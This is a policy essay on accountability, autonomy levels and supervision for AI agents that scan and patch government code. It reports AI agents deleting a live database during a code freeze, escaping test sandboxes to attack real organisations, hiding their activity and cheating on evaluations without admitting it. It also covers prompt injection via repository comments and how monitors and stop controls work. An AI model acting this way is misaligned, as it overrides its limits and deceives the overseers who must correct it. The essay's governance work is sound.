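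Both sides are right, but they are answering different questions. A public body needs to name someone to answer for every decision, but it can name the wrong person. When Parliament or a manager holds an official to account, they ask why the official acted as they did and not otherwise. That question is fair only if the official had the power to act differently, could have known there was reason to, and had enough time to find out and act. An official should therefore answer for an outcome only to the extent that they had the authority, information and time to change it.

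How much a reviewer can answer for is limited by whichever they have least of, authority, information or time. A reviewer with full power to reject a patch and all the test results, but only ninety seconds to decide, can answer for very little. Whoever set that time limit is accountable for the rest.

Senior officials can't avoid responsibility by staying ignorant if "information" includes whatever their job obliges them to find out. British accounting officers must ensure that the board receives regular reports on cyber risk, and a US agency head must ensure an annual report on whether the security programme works. An official who never asked for the report is responsible for that failure because they had the power to ask.

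Under the rule, if a patch that an accounting officer never saw goes wrong, the officer still has to tell a committee what happened and put it right, whoever was at fault. Accounting officers deserve blame for what they controlled, such as the agent's budget, the limits they approved and the people they appointed.

### A central team's agent breaks a department's service

In the first UK pilot, the central team led the scanning, but departments validated the findings and fixed them through their existing procedures, according to the Government Cyber Coordination Centre. The central team was therefore unlikely to break anything. The risk is greater if a central team's agent can install patches in a department's systems.

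The action plan offers a precedent in its "cyber uplift team", central experts who go into an organisation to fix vulnerabilities while the organisation stays responsible for the repair. This is fair when the organisation knows what the experts are doing and can refuse a change. An AI agent working overnight within centrally set limits may make changes before the organisation knows about them or can refuse them.

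US law separates these situations more clearly. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority and functions of the Director and the Secretary*, the Secretary of Homeland Security may hunt for vulnerabilities in civilian agencies' systems without asking or telling the agencies. The Secretary generally needs an agency's request to run security tools on its behalf. The Secretary can also issue an emergency directive ordering an agency head to act against a substantial threat, but must give reasons, keep the directive in force for the shortest practicable time and use the least intrusive means.

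If a threat is imminent and a directive would probably be too slow, the Secretary can go further and authorise the use of central tools that detect and block intrusions. The Secretary must first judge that the threat outweighs the harm the tools might do, and must notify the agency's head and chief information officer in advance and Congress within seven days. The Secretary can't delegate this decision, and so answers for it more personally than for a directive.

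The same principle would work for patching. If the department asked for the agent and set its limits, the department's system owner would answer for the broken service. If the centre set the limits or overrode an objection, the central risk owner would answer. In the UK, that is DSIT's permanent secretary. The department would still answer for anything it knew and failed to pass on, such as the existence of carers' accounts.

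### A supplier's model writes a faulty patch

Even if a department makes a supplier pay for a faulty patch, it can't make the supplier answer to the public. Under the action plan, government organisations remain responsible for managing the risk their suppliers create, and are supposed to do so through contracts, audits and reviews. The Government Cyber Unit holds the largest suppliers to account for risks that affect the whole of government.

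The US position also depends heavily on contracts. CISA's patching directive binds contractors only if their contract applies it (Inside Privacy, *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*), so agencies have to review their contracts and decide what to change. For cloud suppliers, FedRAMP (2026), the programme that vets cloud services for federal use, has made matching vulnerability rules mandatory from 7 December 2026.

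When an AI-written patch causes an outage, responsibility depends on who could have stopped the patch. If the supplier provides only the model and the department's staff test and release its patches, the official who released the patch answers for the outage. The supplier answers to the department if it replaced the model without warning or if the model fell short of the contract's requirements.

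Where the supplier installs changes itself, the department may have no chance to test them first. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted thousands of services across the UK and, by the government's estimate, cost the economy between £1.7 billion and £2.3 billion. The supplier was accountable for that failure. Any official who had accepted automatic updates on an essential service with no means of delaying them was also accountable, to a lesser degree, but the engineers whose screens went blank were not.

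Departments should look out for a contract term under which the model is fit for use "provided that a qualified person reviews all output". Under such a term, which resembles the autopilot's certification, every fault in the model counts as a fault in the review. The department agrees to this before anyone knows how much output there will be.

### Someone leaves a known flaw unfixed and an attacker uses it

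A risk owner who understood the danger and agreed to delay a fix is accountable for the delay, but may have a good defence. CISA (2026) tells federal agencies to fix high-risk vulnerabilities quickly and defer lower-risk ones, so an official who postponed fixing a minor flaw was following the directive. The defence is weaker if the official knew something the ranking left out, such as that the letters contained diagnoses.

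Often nobody decided to ignore the finding that mattered. An agent may list nine hundred findings, and the important one may be number 640. After the attack, a newspaper will report that the department knew, although the finding was only on its list and nobody there had read it. It would be unfair to hold the analyst responsible if they were working through the list in order. The CISO can fairly be held responsible if they let the list grow without asking for more staff or narrowing the search, and so can an accounting officer who refused a request for more staff. Similarly, at Three Mile Island, it was the managers who could have dealt with the clogged pipe.

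Reporting alone doesn't fix this. CISA's earlier directive made agencies report on known exploited vulnerabilities but did not penalise those that missed the deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. The 2026 directive requires agencies' policies to include clear roles and responsibilities, and procedures for validation and enforcement. An agency could use these policies to assign each confirmed vulnerability an owner, who must fix it, mitigate it or sign for the delay by a set date.

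### A supervisor approves what nobody could have checked

Suppose an agent sends one reviewer ninety patches in a six-hour shift, which allows four minutes each. If a proper review takes twenty minutes, the reviewer can check eighteen and approves the other seventy-two without reading them.

The manager who set the workload answers for any bad patch among the seventy-two. The reviewer answers for signing, but only if they could have left the patches unapproved without being punished. A department that scores reviewers on how quickly they clear the queue has taken that choice away, whatever its written policy allows. When the pressure comes from an outside deadline that the manager can't move, the manager should take the problem to the risk owner, who can find more reviewers, order a mitigation or accept a delay.

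None of this works unless reviewers feel able to say they are overwhelmed. The action plan points to NHS England's 2024 guidance on "just culture", under which staff can report mistakes and near misses without fear of retribution. Once a reviewer reports that the queue is unmanageable, the manager can no longer claim ignorance.

### One patch, decision by decision

The table shows how the rule applies to the flaw in the benefits website that let one claimant read another's letters. It is for a UK department that reviews each patch before release. A US agency could replace the risk owner with the authorizing official and the accounting officer with the agency head.

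| Decision | Who decides | Who is consulted | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the agent work on the website's code | System owner | CISO, supplier, data protection officer | System owner |
| Confirm that the flaw is real | Security analyst | A developer who knows the website | Analyst for the check, CISO for the time and tools allowed |
| Keep the letters page open until the patch is ready | Risk owner | System owner, CISO, benefits staff | Risk owner |
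| Accept the patch into the code | Reviewing developer | Security analyst, staff who work with carers | Developer for what a careful review would catch, system owner for the time allowed |
| Release the patch | System owner | CISO, helpline manager | System owner |
| Stop the agent or roll back the patch at night | Engineer on duty | Nobody beforehand | System owner, if the engineer acted in good faith |
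| Tell claimants and the regulator about any breach | Accounting officer | Data protection officer, CISO, lawyers | Accounting officer |

In most rows, the person who makes the decision also answers for the outcome. The night engineer is the exception, because engineers who expect to be blamed for a needless outage will hesitate to use their stop authority. The system owner chose to give the engineer that authority and should defend an honest mistake in using it. Two rows divide responsibility between the person who did the checking and the person who decided how much time to allow for it. Otherwise, the analyst and the developer would take the blame even when they had too little time to check properly.

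Consultation also needs limits. If the helpline manager could block a release, they would be making the decision and would have to answer for the delay. In the table, the manager is consulted, but the system owner can overrule them and record why.

### What the decision record must hold

The record is what lets a department apply the rule after something has gone wrong. US agencies already assemble a package for each authorisation, with a security and privacy plan, assessment reports and a list of remaining work. That covers a whole system. A single patch needs something shorter, which should hold:

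- the finding, the time the agent reported it and the time a named person first read it
- the agent and model version, its instructions and the limits in force
- the exact change, and how to restore the previous version
- the tests that staff or the agent ran, their results, and anything important that remained untested
- who made each decision, and what else they had the power to do
- what the decision-maker saw, how long they had, how long they took and how many other decisions they made that shift
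- any objection, and the reason for overruling it
- any risk accepted, who accepted it and the date the acceptance expires
- what happened after release, including any rollback or harm to the public.

Software can fill in most of this automatically, and it should store the entries where the agent can't alter them. The decision-maker should write the reason, even if it is only one sentence. An inquiry needs to know what the official believed, which even a fluent explanation from the agent would not show. Routine patches don't each need a signed reason. If the agent installs them within set limits, the important decision was the choice of limits, so one full record of that choice can cover them all, with an automatic log for each patch.

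The largest decision comes earlier, when a department first lets an agent change a live service. The National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending for Parliament, once recommended that accounting officers give positive assurance on the record before key decisions on carrying out a policy. Amyas Morse, then head of the Office, warned in PoliticsHome's *Accountability to Parliament for taxpayers' money* that ministers' goals had come to weigh increasingly on these officials. Ministers eager to announce AI defences could exert the same pressure. Signing a statement that the agent is ready and that enough people are available to supervise it would make it harder for an accounting officer to give way quietly.

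### Scrutiny when the details are secret

A record of an unfixed vulnerability would help attackers, so a department can't simply publish it. But many of the facts that matter for accountability are safe to share. A committee can learn how many serious vulnerabilities passed their deadline, who accepted the delays and how many patches each reviewer handled without learning where the weaknesses are. Departments should therefore keep the technical details in a separate, restricted part of the record.

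FISMA uses a similar arrangement. Agencies send Congress an annual unclassified security report, with a classified annex if necessary, and must put as much as practicable in the unclassified part. For each major incident, the report must cover the agency's earlier risk assessments and whether the affected system met its security requirements. Agencies must also notify Congress within seven days of having reasonable grounds to conclude that a major incident has occurred. Legislators can then compare what officials knew before an incident with what they say about it afterwards.

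Someone independent has to check the restricted part. Under the U.S. Code, most agencies have their security programmes evaluated each year by their inspector general, an internal watchdog, or by an outside auditor the inspector general chooses. The evaluators test a representative sample of systems and must protect any information that could weaken security if disclosed. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, also reviews agencies' security periodically. Independent checking is weaker for national security systems, where the agency head chooses the evaluator and the Office of Management and Budget receives only a summary and assessment of the results.

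In the UK this work falls to the National Audit Office, whose *Transparency Report 2025-26* (2026) describes its independence from government. Its head is an officer of the House of Commons. Its auditors are due to receive updates twice a year on how the government is carrying out their recommendations on cyber security. The Commons' Public Accounts Committee can then question the officials responsible. The committee's *NAO financial audit insights 2024-25* (2026) records a session in which the Treasury's permanent secretary and the Environment Agency's chief executive gave evidence, with the head of the audit office in attendance. An accounting officer could answer for a defence agent in the same way, taking questions on staffing and limits in public and on particular flaws in private.

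An annual evaluation may be too slow for an agent that makes hundreds of changes a week. Auditors could instead sample records at random throughout the year, choosing the sample themselves so that the department can't pick its best cases. They could then ask the reviewer of a patch to explain why it was approved. If the reviewer can't, the auditor should next check how much time the department allowed for the review.

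Much of the secrecy can also be temporary. After its pilot had dealt with the critical weaknesses, the Government Cyber Coordination Centre published an account of one that let an outsider run their own code on a government project's build system by posting a specially written comment. The account explained how the attack worked without naming the service. A department could set a release date for each restricted record when it closes the case, and require a named official to justify any extension. Records of some flaws will need to stay restricted for longer, because other public bodies may still be running the same old software.

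## Deciding what the AI may do without approval

Someone must set a defence agent's limits before anyone can be accountable for them. DIGIT reports that the NCSC advises deciding first how much autonomy an agent needs, because some agents only make suggestions while others can change live systems with little or no human intervention. The autonomy needed will usually vary by action.

### Five levels of autonomy

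*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) sets out a five-level scheme for deciding what an AI may do without approval. The paper covers AI systems that write software, defend it and test it for flaws.

| Level | What the agent does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Supplies information at most | Carry out the action |
| L1, advisory | Proposes an action | Decide, then carry out the action themselves |
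| L2, approved autonomy | Prepares an action and carries it out once someone agrees | Approve or refuse each action |
| L3, bounded autonomy | Acts by itself within agreed limits | Set the limits, watch, halt the agent if necessary and check a sample afterwards |
| L4, full autonomy | Acts by itself | Learn about the action afterwards, if at all |

At L2, a human approves an action before the AI takes it, and at L3, a human supervises the AI as it acts within set limits. Ghanem thinks most disputes about "human oversight" are about which of these levels people mean.

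The scale is based on a model that Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000 for automation in fields such as aviation. They divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer could automate each stage to a different degree, on a ten-level scale that ran from a computer that gives no help to one that acts and ignores the human. Ghanem keeps the last two stages and reduces the ten levels to five.

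Dropping the first two stages simplifies the scheme, but it can hide how much an agent influences a decision. An agent that only recommends patches is at L1, even if it also chose which files to read and which test results to show. The official would then decide based only on what the agent selected. A department that calls an agent "advisory" should therefore also check whether the agent gathered the evidence.

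### Three human roles

Ghanem separates three jobs that people often treat as one. The operator performs or approves individual actions at L0 to L2, and needs to know the task well and have enough time for it. Ghanem argues that an operator without these should not count as oversight. The supervisor works mainly at L3, and watches the agent, halts it if necessary and audits a sample of its work. This requires an overview of the whole process rather than close knowledge of every patch. The accountable owner decides what the software should do, which actions may reach L3 or L4 and how much risk to accept, and answers for the outcome at every level.

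In a UK department, the developer who reviews a patch is an operator and the night engineer is a supervisor. The system owner and the risk owner split the accountable owner's job. Ghanem wants the accountable owner to be independent of the team that builds or operates the models, so if the system owner's staff run the agent, the risk owner should sign its limits. The night engineer should be free to tighten those limits at any time, but only the risk owner should be free to widen them.

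### Matching the level to the action

Ghanem uses five criteria to set the highest level for an action. Consequence is how much harm a mistake would do. Reversibility, which Ghanem considers the most important, is whether staff can undo the action and how quickly. Time-criticality compares the time available with the time a competent person needs to review the action. Verifiability is whether anything independent of the agent can check the result. Adversarial exposure is whether an attacker could influence what the agent sees or tamper with the model itself.

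| Highest level | When an action qualifies | Ghanem's example |
|---|---|---|
| L4 | Software can undo it quickly, a mistake would do little harm, an independent check exists and attackers cannot influence it | Removing duplicate security alerts |
| L3 | It meets all but one of the L4 conditions, or it is too urgent for a review and staff can either undo it or check it independently | Releasing a tested patch to a few users first, with automatic rollback |
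| L2 | A mistake would be serious or hard to undo, and there is time for an informed review | Accepting AI-written login code |
| L1 | No independent check exists, and a mistake would be serious or attackers could influence the action | Interpreting odd behaviour in an industrial control system |
| People only | It changes the rules the agent works under | Widening the agent's limits, replacing its model or switching off a security control |

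The independent check is the hardest condition to judge. Ordinary software tests qualify for the faults they cover, because their results don't depend on an AI model's output. A second AI model may have the same weaknesses as the agent's model, even if it comes from another company. Ghanem's test compares how often the second model misses the agent's mistakes with how often it misses mistakes from other sources. If it misses 30% of the agent's mistakes and 10% of the others, the two models tend to fail together, and the department should not count the second as an independent check.

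Read literally, the rule would allow L3 for an urgent, irreversible action as long as a good test exists, but Ghanem's definition of L3 covers only reversible actions with limited consequences. A department should follow the definition. It also has to decide for itself what counts as "high" or "low". Ghanem's paper reports no experiments. One of its main claims, that people catch more errors by auditing a sample of an agent's work than by approving many individual actions, is a hypothesis that follows from older research on automation.

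Official guidance is stricter. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which British, American, Canadian and New Zealand agencies co-wrote, recommends using AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A public body that lets an agent change a live service should be able to explain why that change is low-risk.

### The argument over machine speed

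The case for letting AI agents act without approval is that attackers can move faster than people can respond. When the NCSC announced Cyber Shield, a planned national system of AI agents that find and fix weaknesses, it warned that AI could already shorten attackers' search for vulnerabilities from weeks to minutes, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. Computer Weekly reports that the agency envisioned "red" agents looking for weaknesses and "blue" agents defending against them, without necessarily needing human intervention. Some decisions can't wait for approval. If a server is sending stolen records to an attacker, an engineer who takes twenty minutes to reach a laptop may be too late to stop the transfer.

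In October 2026 the Treasury announced £60 million for the shield and said it would scope a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for trying out AI cyber defence tools. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) notes that the announcement did not specify how far the tools would act without human oversight.

The best-known objection comes from Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, who argued in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) that defenders cannot use AI in the same way attackers can. Martin explains that an attacker's tool gets a clear signal when it succeeds, because the break-in either works or doesn't, and AI is good at tasks with clear signals. Defence often has no such signal. A failed defensive action can also break the live system it was meant to protect, whereas a failed attack may do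 the attacker no harm. Chismon wrote that a botched defence would look much like an attack to some board members. He concluded that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it.

Chismon also argued that many of the obstacles to better defence are political. Heaton (2026), in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, repeats some of his examples, such as finding money to replace an old server or getting approval for a firewall change when nobody knows what it might break. A faster agent would not solve either problem. According to Heaton, the NCSC recommends starting where the tool only advises people, covers a limited set of systems and does nothing staff couldn't easily undo. The NCSC's post also lists five factors for judging an automated action: reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Reach is a useful addition because Ghanem has no direct equivalent,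 and the same bad patch does far more harm on fifty services than on one.

The argument about signals is less convincing for patching than for defence in general. By repeating its attack on a test copy, an agent can tell fairly clearly whether the attack still works, but it gets a much weaker sign of whether the patch has locked out carers. The objection therefore applies mainly to releasing a patch. Chismon is right that a person must answer for what the agent does, but that person need not approve every action. An official can also answer for the limits they set, provided they understood what the agent might do within them.

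The threat has grown since Chismon wrote. In December the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI changes the risk calculation for every organisation. Waiting may now do more harm than it did in September, but a bad patch does just as much damage as before.

### Working out what a delay costs

A simple calculation can show when approval is worth the wait. A department should wait for a reviewer when:

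**reduction in the chance of a harmful patch × cost of an outage > chance of exploitation per hour × hours of delay × cost of a breach**

The left side is the average loss that the review prevents, and the right side is the average loss from leaving the flaw open during the review. Suppose, with invented figures, that review cuts the share of harmful patches from 4% to 1%, an outage costs £500,000, a breach costs £5 million and the review takes eight hours. The review then saves an average of £15,000 per patch (3% of £500,000).

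If there is a 0.1% chance each hour that someone will exploit the flaw, waiting eight hours adds about a 0.8% chance of a £5 million breach. The delay costs £40,000 on average, so the department would do better to let the agent release the patch. If the hourly chance is 0.01%, the delay costs only £4,000, and the patch should go to a reviewer.

The two sides are equal when the chance of an attack during the whole eight hours is 0.3%. Nobody can estimate that chance precisely, but officials will often know whether it is above or below that figure. It is very likely above for a flaw in a public website that criminals are already exploiting elsewhere, and probably below for a flaw in an internal tool that only the department knows about.

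A shorter review can also make approval worth waiting for. At 0.1% an hour, each hour of delay costs £5,000, so a three-hour review would break even. If a reviewer could check an urgent patch just as well in one hour, waiting would leave the department £10,000 better off than releasing at once. A department considering giving its agent more autonomy should therefore first find out why reviews take so long. In many cases the patch will have spent most of the eight hours in a queue.

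On these figures, requiring approval for a patch does more harm than skipping it when an attack is likely and reviewers are slow, and less when an attack is unlikely. Neither side of the argument over machine speed is therefore right about every patch. The risk owner can do the calculation in advance for each kind of patch and write the result into the agent's limits.

### What the calculation leaves out

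The formula covers only two choices, but it is often possible to put a mitigation in place while the reviewer works. If a firewall rule cut the chance of attack by three-quarters, the £40,000 cost of waiting would fall to £10,000, and approval would be worthwhile again. The department would still have to count any harm from the mitigation, such as blocking an advice charity that opens many claimants' letters in a row.

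It also assumes that the patch works. If the patch blocks one attack but leaves the flaw in place, releasing it early gains little and may lead staff to stop looking. Some harmful patches might not cause an outage but instead open a new flaw or miscalculate payments for weeks before anyone notices, costing far more than £500,000. A reliable rollback, by contrast, makes an outage cheaper and so weakens the case for waiting.

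The hourly chance of attack can also change during the delay. It may be tiny at first, then rise a hundredfold within a day after a researcher publishes details of the flaw. A department should redo the calculation when such news arrives, even if the patch is already awaiting review.

Averages are misleading when one agent looks after many services, because installing the same faulty patch on fifty websites could make them all fail on the same morning and overwhelm helplines and engineers who could cope with one outage. Releasing the patch to one service first reduces this danger but leaves the other forty-nine exposed for longer.

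Finally, the calculation adds up harms to different people as if the harms were interchangeable. An outage may stop a new claimant from getting money for food, while a breach may reveal someone else's diagnosis. Valuing both in pounds helps officials compare options, but it doesn't settle which harm they are entitled to risk. Officials may also have legal duties that apply regardless of the result.

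### Three actions, from safest to riskiest

The first action is scanning one of the department's own public code repositories. Ghanem puts automated code analysis in an isolated environment at L4, since it changes nothing and people check the findings later. But outsiders can often add comments or suggested changes to a public repository, and these could contain hidden instructions for the agent. Attackers can therefore influence the scan, which moves it down to L3. L4 is still reasonable if the agent has no network connection or credentials and can only add findings to a list, because planted text could then do little more than corrupt the list.

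The next action is updating a library, which is ready-made code that developers use for common jobs such as handling dates. Staff can usually restore the old version, and ordinary tests can show whether the website still works. Ghanem would allow L3 for releasing a patch if there are thorough tests and automatic rollback, and L2 otherwise. Library updates can follow the same rule. The agent should take them only from approved sources, because attackers sometimes hide malicious code in library updates. An update to a library that handles passwords should be treated like the third action, even if it looks routine.

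The third action is changing the login code on a payments service. Ghanem puts changes to login code at L2 and has a person review the code before seeing the agent's explanation, so that the explanation can't bias the review. A second model can give another opinion. Staff may be able to restore the old code in minutes, but they can't recover personal data that a stranger has copied, and they may never recover money sent to the wrong account.

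The formula gives the same answer. If a bad login patch could itself cause a £5 million breach, review saves 3% of that sum, or £150,000. Waiting eight hours costs much less, £40,000, even at the higher chance of attack. If criminals are already using the flaw, the department should protect or close the login page and bring in a reviewer immediately.

### A model delegation

The risk owner should write down what the agent may do, in terms a tired engineer can apply. The example below covers library updates on the benefits website. A department would need to choose its own figures.

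| Term | Wording |
|---|---|
| Scope | The agent may update the website's open-source libraries from approved sources. It may work on the test copy at any time and on the live site from 1 a.m. to 5 a.m. It takes instructions only from the website's operations team. |
| Release | The agent releases one update at a time, to 5% of visitors first. All tests must pass, including those with carers' accounts, and automatic rollback must have worked in that night's check. |
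| Credentials | The agent has its own identity, which no person or other agent may use. Its credentials expire at 5 a.m. each night. They open the website's code and release system, but no claimant's records. |
| Forbidden actions | The agent must not change login, payment or access-control code, including libraries that perform these jobs. It must not alter tests or logs, switch off a security control, extend its own permissions, start other agents or contact any system outside the approved list. |
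| Uncertainty | If the agent is unsure whether an action is allowed, it stops and asks the engineer on duty. Silence does not count as approval. |
| Expiry | The delegation ends after 90 days, or as soon as anyone changes the model. It does not renew automatically. |
| Withdrawal | The engineer withdraws the delegation after any attempt at a forbidden action, any gap in the logs or a second rollback within seven days. The agent may then only propose updates until the risk owner signs a new delegation. |
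| Stop authority | The engineer on duty holds it at all hours. If the engineer does not answer an alert within five minutes, it passes to a named deputy. If the deputy does not answer within another five, monitoring software halts the agent. |
| Accountability | The system owner answers for the website, and the risk owner answers for accepting these limits. |

Written prohibitions are not enough, so a department should also block each forbidden action in software wherever it can. For example, an agent with no credentials for the payments system can't change it, however badly it misreads its instructions. Ghanem describes a 2025 trial in which a coding agent deleted a live database during a declared code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. The supplier responded by separating test data from live data, improving rollback and adding a mode in which the agent could only plan.

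The terms on instructions and logs address a danger that the Australian Cyber Security Centre illustrates with a hypothetical patching agent. The agent has broad access to a company's devices, and a malicious employee asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. Because nobody has limited what it can delete or whose instructions it should follow, the agent does both, destroying records that might have exposed an attack. The guidance recommends denying agents write access to logs and using software that automatically cuts their permissions when they behave unexpectedly.

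It also warns against checking permissions only when an agent starts work. If the engineer tightens the limits at 2 a.m., an agent that last checked them at 1 a.m. would carry on under the old ones. Permissions should be checked again before every release. The 90-day expiry serves a similar purpose over a longer period by making the risk owner look at the agent's record before letting it continue.

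### Who can stop the agent at night

An agent that works at night needs someone who is awake, or can be woken by an alert, and can stop it. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the NCSC's interim advice of August 2026 calls for a named person to be responsible for an agent's operation, and for a way to halt the agent immediately. Where necessary, halting includes cutting the agent's access to the network and its connection to the model. It should also include ending the agent's logged-in sessions, because cancelling a password doesn't always close them.

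The stop control has to work without the agent's cooperation. Ghanem points out that an attacker who has corrupted a model has also compromised every check that relies on it. The monitoring software in the delegation should therefore be a simple program that follows fixed rules, such as halting the agent whenever it contacts an unapproved system. In this delegation, the risk owner has to choose those rules and answer for them.

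Stopping the agent should be easier than restarting it. An honest worry is reason enough for the engineer to stop it, because a needless halt usually delays only one night's updates. If the halt would leave a serious flaw unpatched, the engineer should wake someone who can install the patch by hand. The risk owner should approve any restart after seeing what went wrong, because an engineer facing a long queue of updates may be tempted to switch the agent back on too soon.

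### Why withdrawal needs rehearsal

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated environment for security tests and reached another company's live systems. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The models' instructions described the exercise as a simulation with no internet access, but the internet was connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the test environment.

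The earliest of these incidents happened in April, and Anthropic found it in July. The two organisations it had managed to contact by then had not noticed anything either. Stop authority would have been useless during those three months because nobody knew there was anything to stop. Anthropic halted all its cyber tests the day it saw the problem, but took four more days to notify the organisations and was still trying to reach the third when it published its account.

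The models did not stop reliably. One identified its target as a real company and continued the attack. Another inferred that it might be on the real internet, then concluded that it was still in a simulation. The newest stopped after identifying its target as real, though Anthropic thought it should have stopped sooner. Three cases are too few to show that newer models are safer, and a department shouldn't rely on an agent to notice that it has gone beyond what it is authorised to do.

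ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* (2026) reports that agents in AISI tests also took potentially harmful actions against real people and organisations, including an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project, which one of the project's human maintainers caught. After people raised the alarm, some agents edited their earlier activity to make it look harmless.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the rate could be much higher or lower for a patching agent that updates libraries. The models in these incidents were doing security tests without some of their usual safeguards, and Anthropic's had explicit instructions to break into something. The incidents are more useful as evidence that the people in charge believed the limits were in place but had not checked closely enough.

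A department should therefore test the limits on what the agent can do, as well as the stop button. In a rehearsal, staff could have a harmless program use the agent's identity to try a forbidden connection at 2 a.m., without warning the engineer on duty. They would record how long it took for the attempt to trigger an alert, for someone to respond and for the agent to lose all access. They should then check that the website still works and that every server is running the same software version, since the halt may have interrupted an update. The rehearsal could reveal, with little risk of harm, that the connection isn't blocked or that alerts go to someone who has left the department.

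The rehearsal should continue into the next day, because withdrawing an agent leaves its work undone. A department that can no longer update software libraries by hand will be reluctant to withdraw the agent even when it should. Staff could run the service without the agent for a day or two to see how far updates fall behind. They should also practise finding the right contact at an outside organisation, which would have helped Anthropic.

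Departments can't yet rely on a national plan, because in October 2026 the UK government said it was working out how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. Narayan told Parliament that government must be able to establish quickly what went wrong, contain the risks and support the people affected. The Cabinet Office warned that a major incident could unfold faster and spread more widely than the incidents governments are designed to handle. If many departments share an agent, a fault in it could force all of them to withdraw it on the same night. They should rehearse this withdrawal together, and agree beforehand who can order a halt across government and how night engineers would check that the order is genuine.

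## Supervising the search for flaws and checking the results

A search for flaws needs supervision even when an agent only reads code and changes nothing, because the code may leave the department and each search produces a list of weaknesses that somebody must check, rank and keep secret. An agent that probes a running system can also damage it. The two UK pilots of 2026 show how one government handled some of this work, though officials have published far more about the first than the second.

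### The first UK pilot

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and DSIT, ran the first pilot as a month of weekly hackathons. Teams working across nine government organisations used AI models to scan public code, with help from AISI and NCSC specialists. The centre let each team build its own tools and described three of the designs when it published its results in June.

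One team built a pipeline of six AI stages called triage, validator, auditor, tracer, judge and summary. Each stage challenged the previous one's work. In one case the agent downgraded a finding after establishing that a backup mechanism was in place. Only a person could escalate a finding, and a team member first checked every line, confirmed again that the weakness was exposed and dealt with false positives. That person still depended on what the pipeline passed on. If an early stage of such a pipeline wrongly drops a flaw, nobody will see it unless the team keeps and samples the rejected findings.

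Another team started with ordinary scanning tools that follow fixed rules, such as Gitleaks, which looks for passwords left in code. An AI model then used the tools' ranked results as leads while checking the code against public catalogues of common weaknesses. A second AI stage looked for ways to combine several findings into one attack, and a third checked whether the findings were viable. The fixed tools give a reviewer a reproducible starting point, but they may steer the model towards the kinds of flaw that scanners already recognise.

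One department used an audit of hundreds of services to write five "Skills", reusable instructions for Anthropic's Claude models. Different staff could then run the same checks on every repository. But a mistake in a Skill would recur in every scan, so each Skill needs an owner who tests any change to it.

The pilot produced 407 findings and cost £13,000 in tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. That is about £32 per finding, before salaries. The critical weaknesses included ways to bypass a login, expose data and run an attacker's code. Departments already knew about some of the findings and had other safeguards in place, but some findings were new. Departments fixed all the critical weaknesses, and the centre reported no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

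The centre concluded that the design of the pipeline mattered more than the choice of model. When tasks were well designed, many models scanned code about equally well, including some slightly behind the leading ones. The best findings still relied heavily on people who could break the problem down and knew the wider context.

### Project Dromos and what remains unpublished

The two pilots make up Project Dromos. In October 2026, Narayan told Parliament that they had found and addressed 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories across 18 departments. If that total and the first pilot's 407 measure the same thing, the second pilot accounts for 945.

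On the day of Narayan's statement, the Cabinet Office called the 1,352 vulnerabilities "potential", which suggests that nobody had confirmed some of them. In that case, "addressed" might include closing a false alarm without changing any code. If all 1,352 were confirmed, people probably had to check many more candidates to find them.

The government has not published an equivalent account of the second pilot, and the Cabinet Office's press release links only to the case study on the first. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre had planned for the second pilot to include more departments, more models and private government code. Other public bodies would find it especially useful to know how the pilot protected that code.

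Chapman notes that the government has not broken down the 1,352 flaws by severity or department. The government says departments fixed every critical flaw but does not say how many there were, so outsiders can't tell whether the pilots removed hundreds of serious flaws or mostly minor ones. The official accounts also omit the false-positive rate, the staff hours and the time departments took to fix each flaw.

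Chapman also reports that the government is spending another £24 million to expand the programme. At the first pilot's rate, that would pay for the tokens needed to produce about 750,000 findings. Unless the government plans to scan on that scale, most of the money will presumably go on people, systems and repairs.

### Whether the models cheated

Press reports that every model the UK tested had tried to cheat, such as *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), concern AISI's own laboratory tests rather than the government pilots. The primary source is AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. Each model had to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system. AISI counted a shortcut as cheating if it was outside the task's scope or broke its rules, regardless of any intent to deceive.

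Constantin reports cheating rates for five models over 475 runs each, ranging from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Models cheated by searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target and probing the testing software for answers. AISI used an AI monitor to detect these attempts and treats the rates as minimums because the monitor may have missed some. AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability.

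These rates come from a different task, so they don't show how often an agent would exceed its limits while scanning a department's code. AISI's findings about honesty are more useful to a supervisor. The models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often left out the cheating too. A supervisor should therefore check what an agent did against network and system logs that the agent cannot edit.

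AISI accidentally made one test impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert. A scan of well-written code could create a similar situation because there may be no flaws to find. The supervisor should tell the agent that an empty report is acceptable, and managers should not judge a scan by the number of findings.

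### Authorising a scan

The system owner should authorise each scan in writing. The authorisation should list the exact repositories and systems, and state whether the agent may only read code or may also attack a running copy. It should also specify the agent's accounts and network access, a spending cap and an end date.

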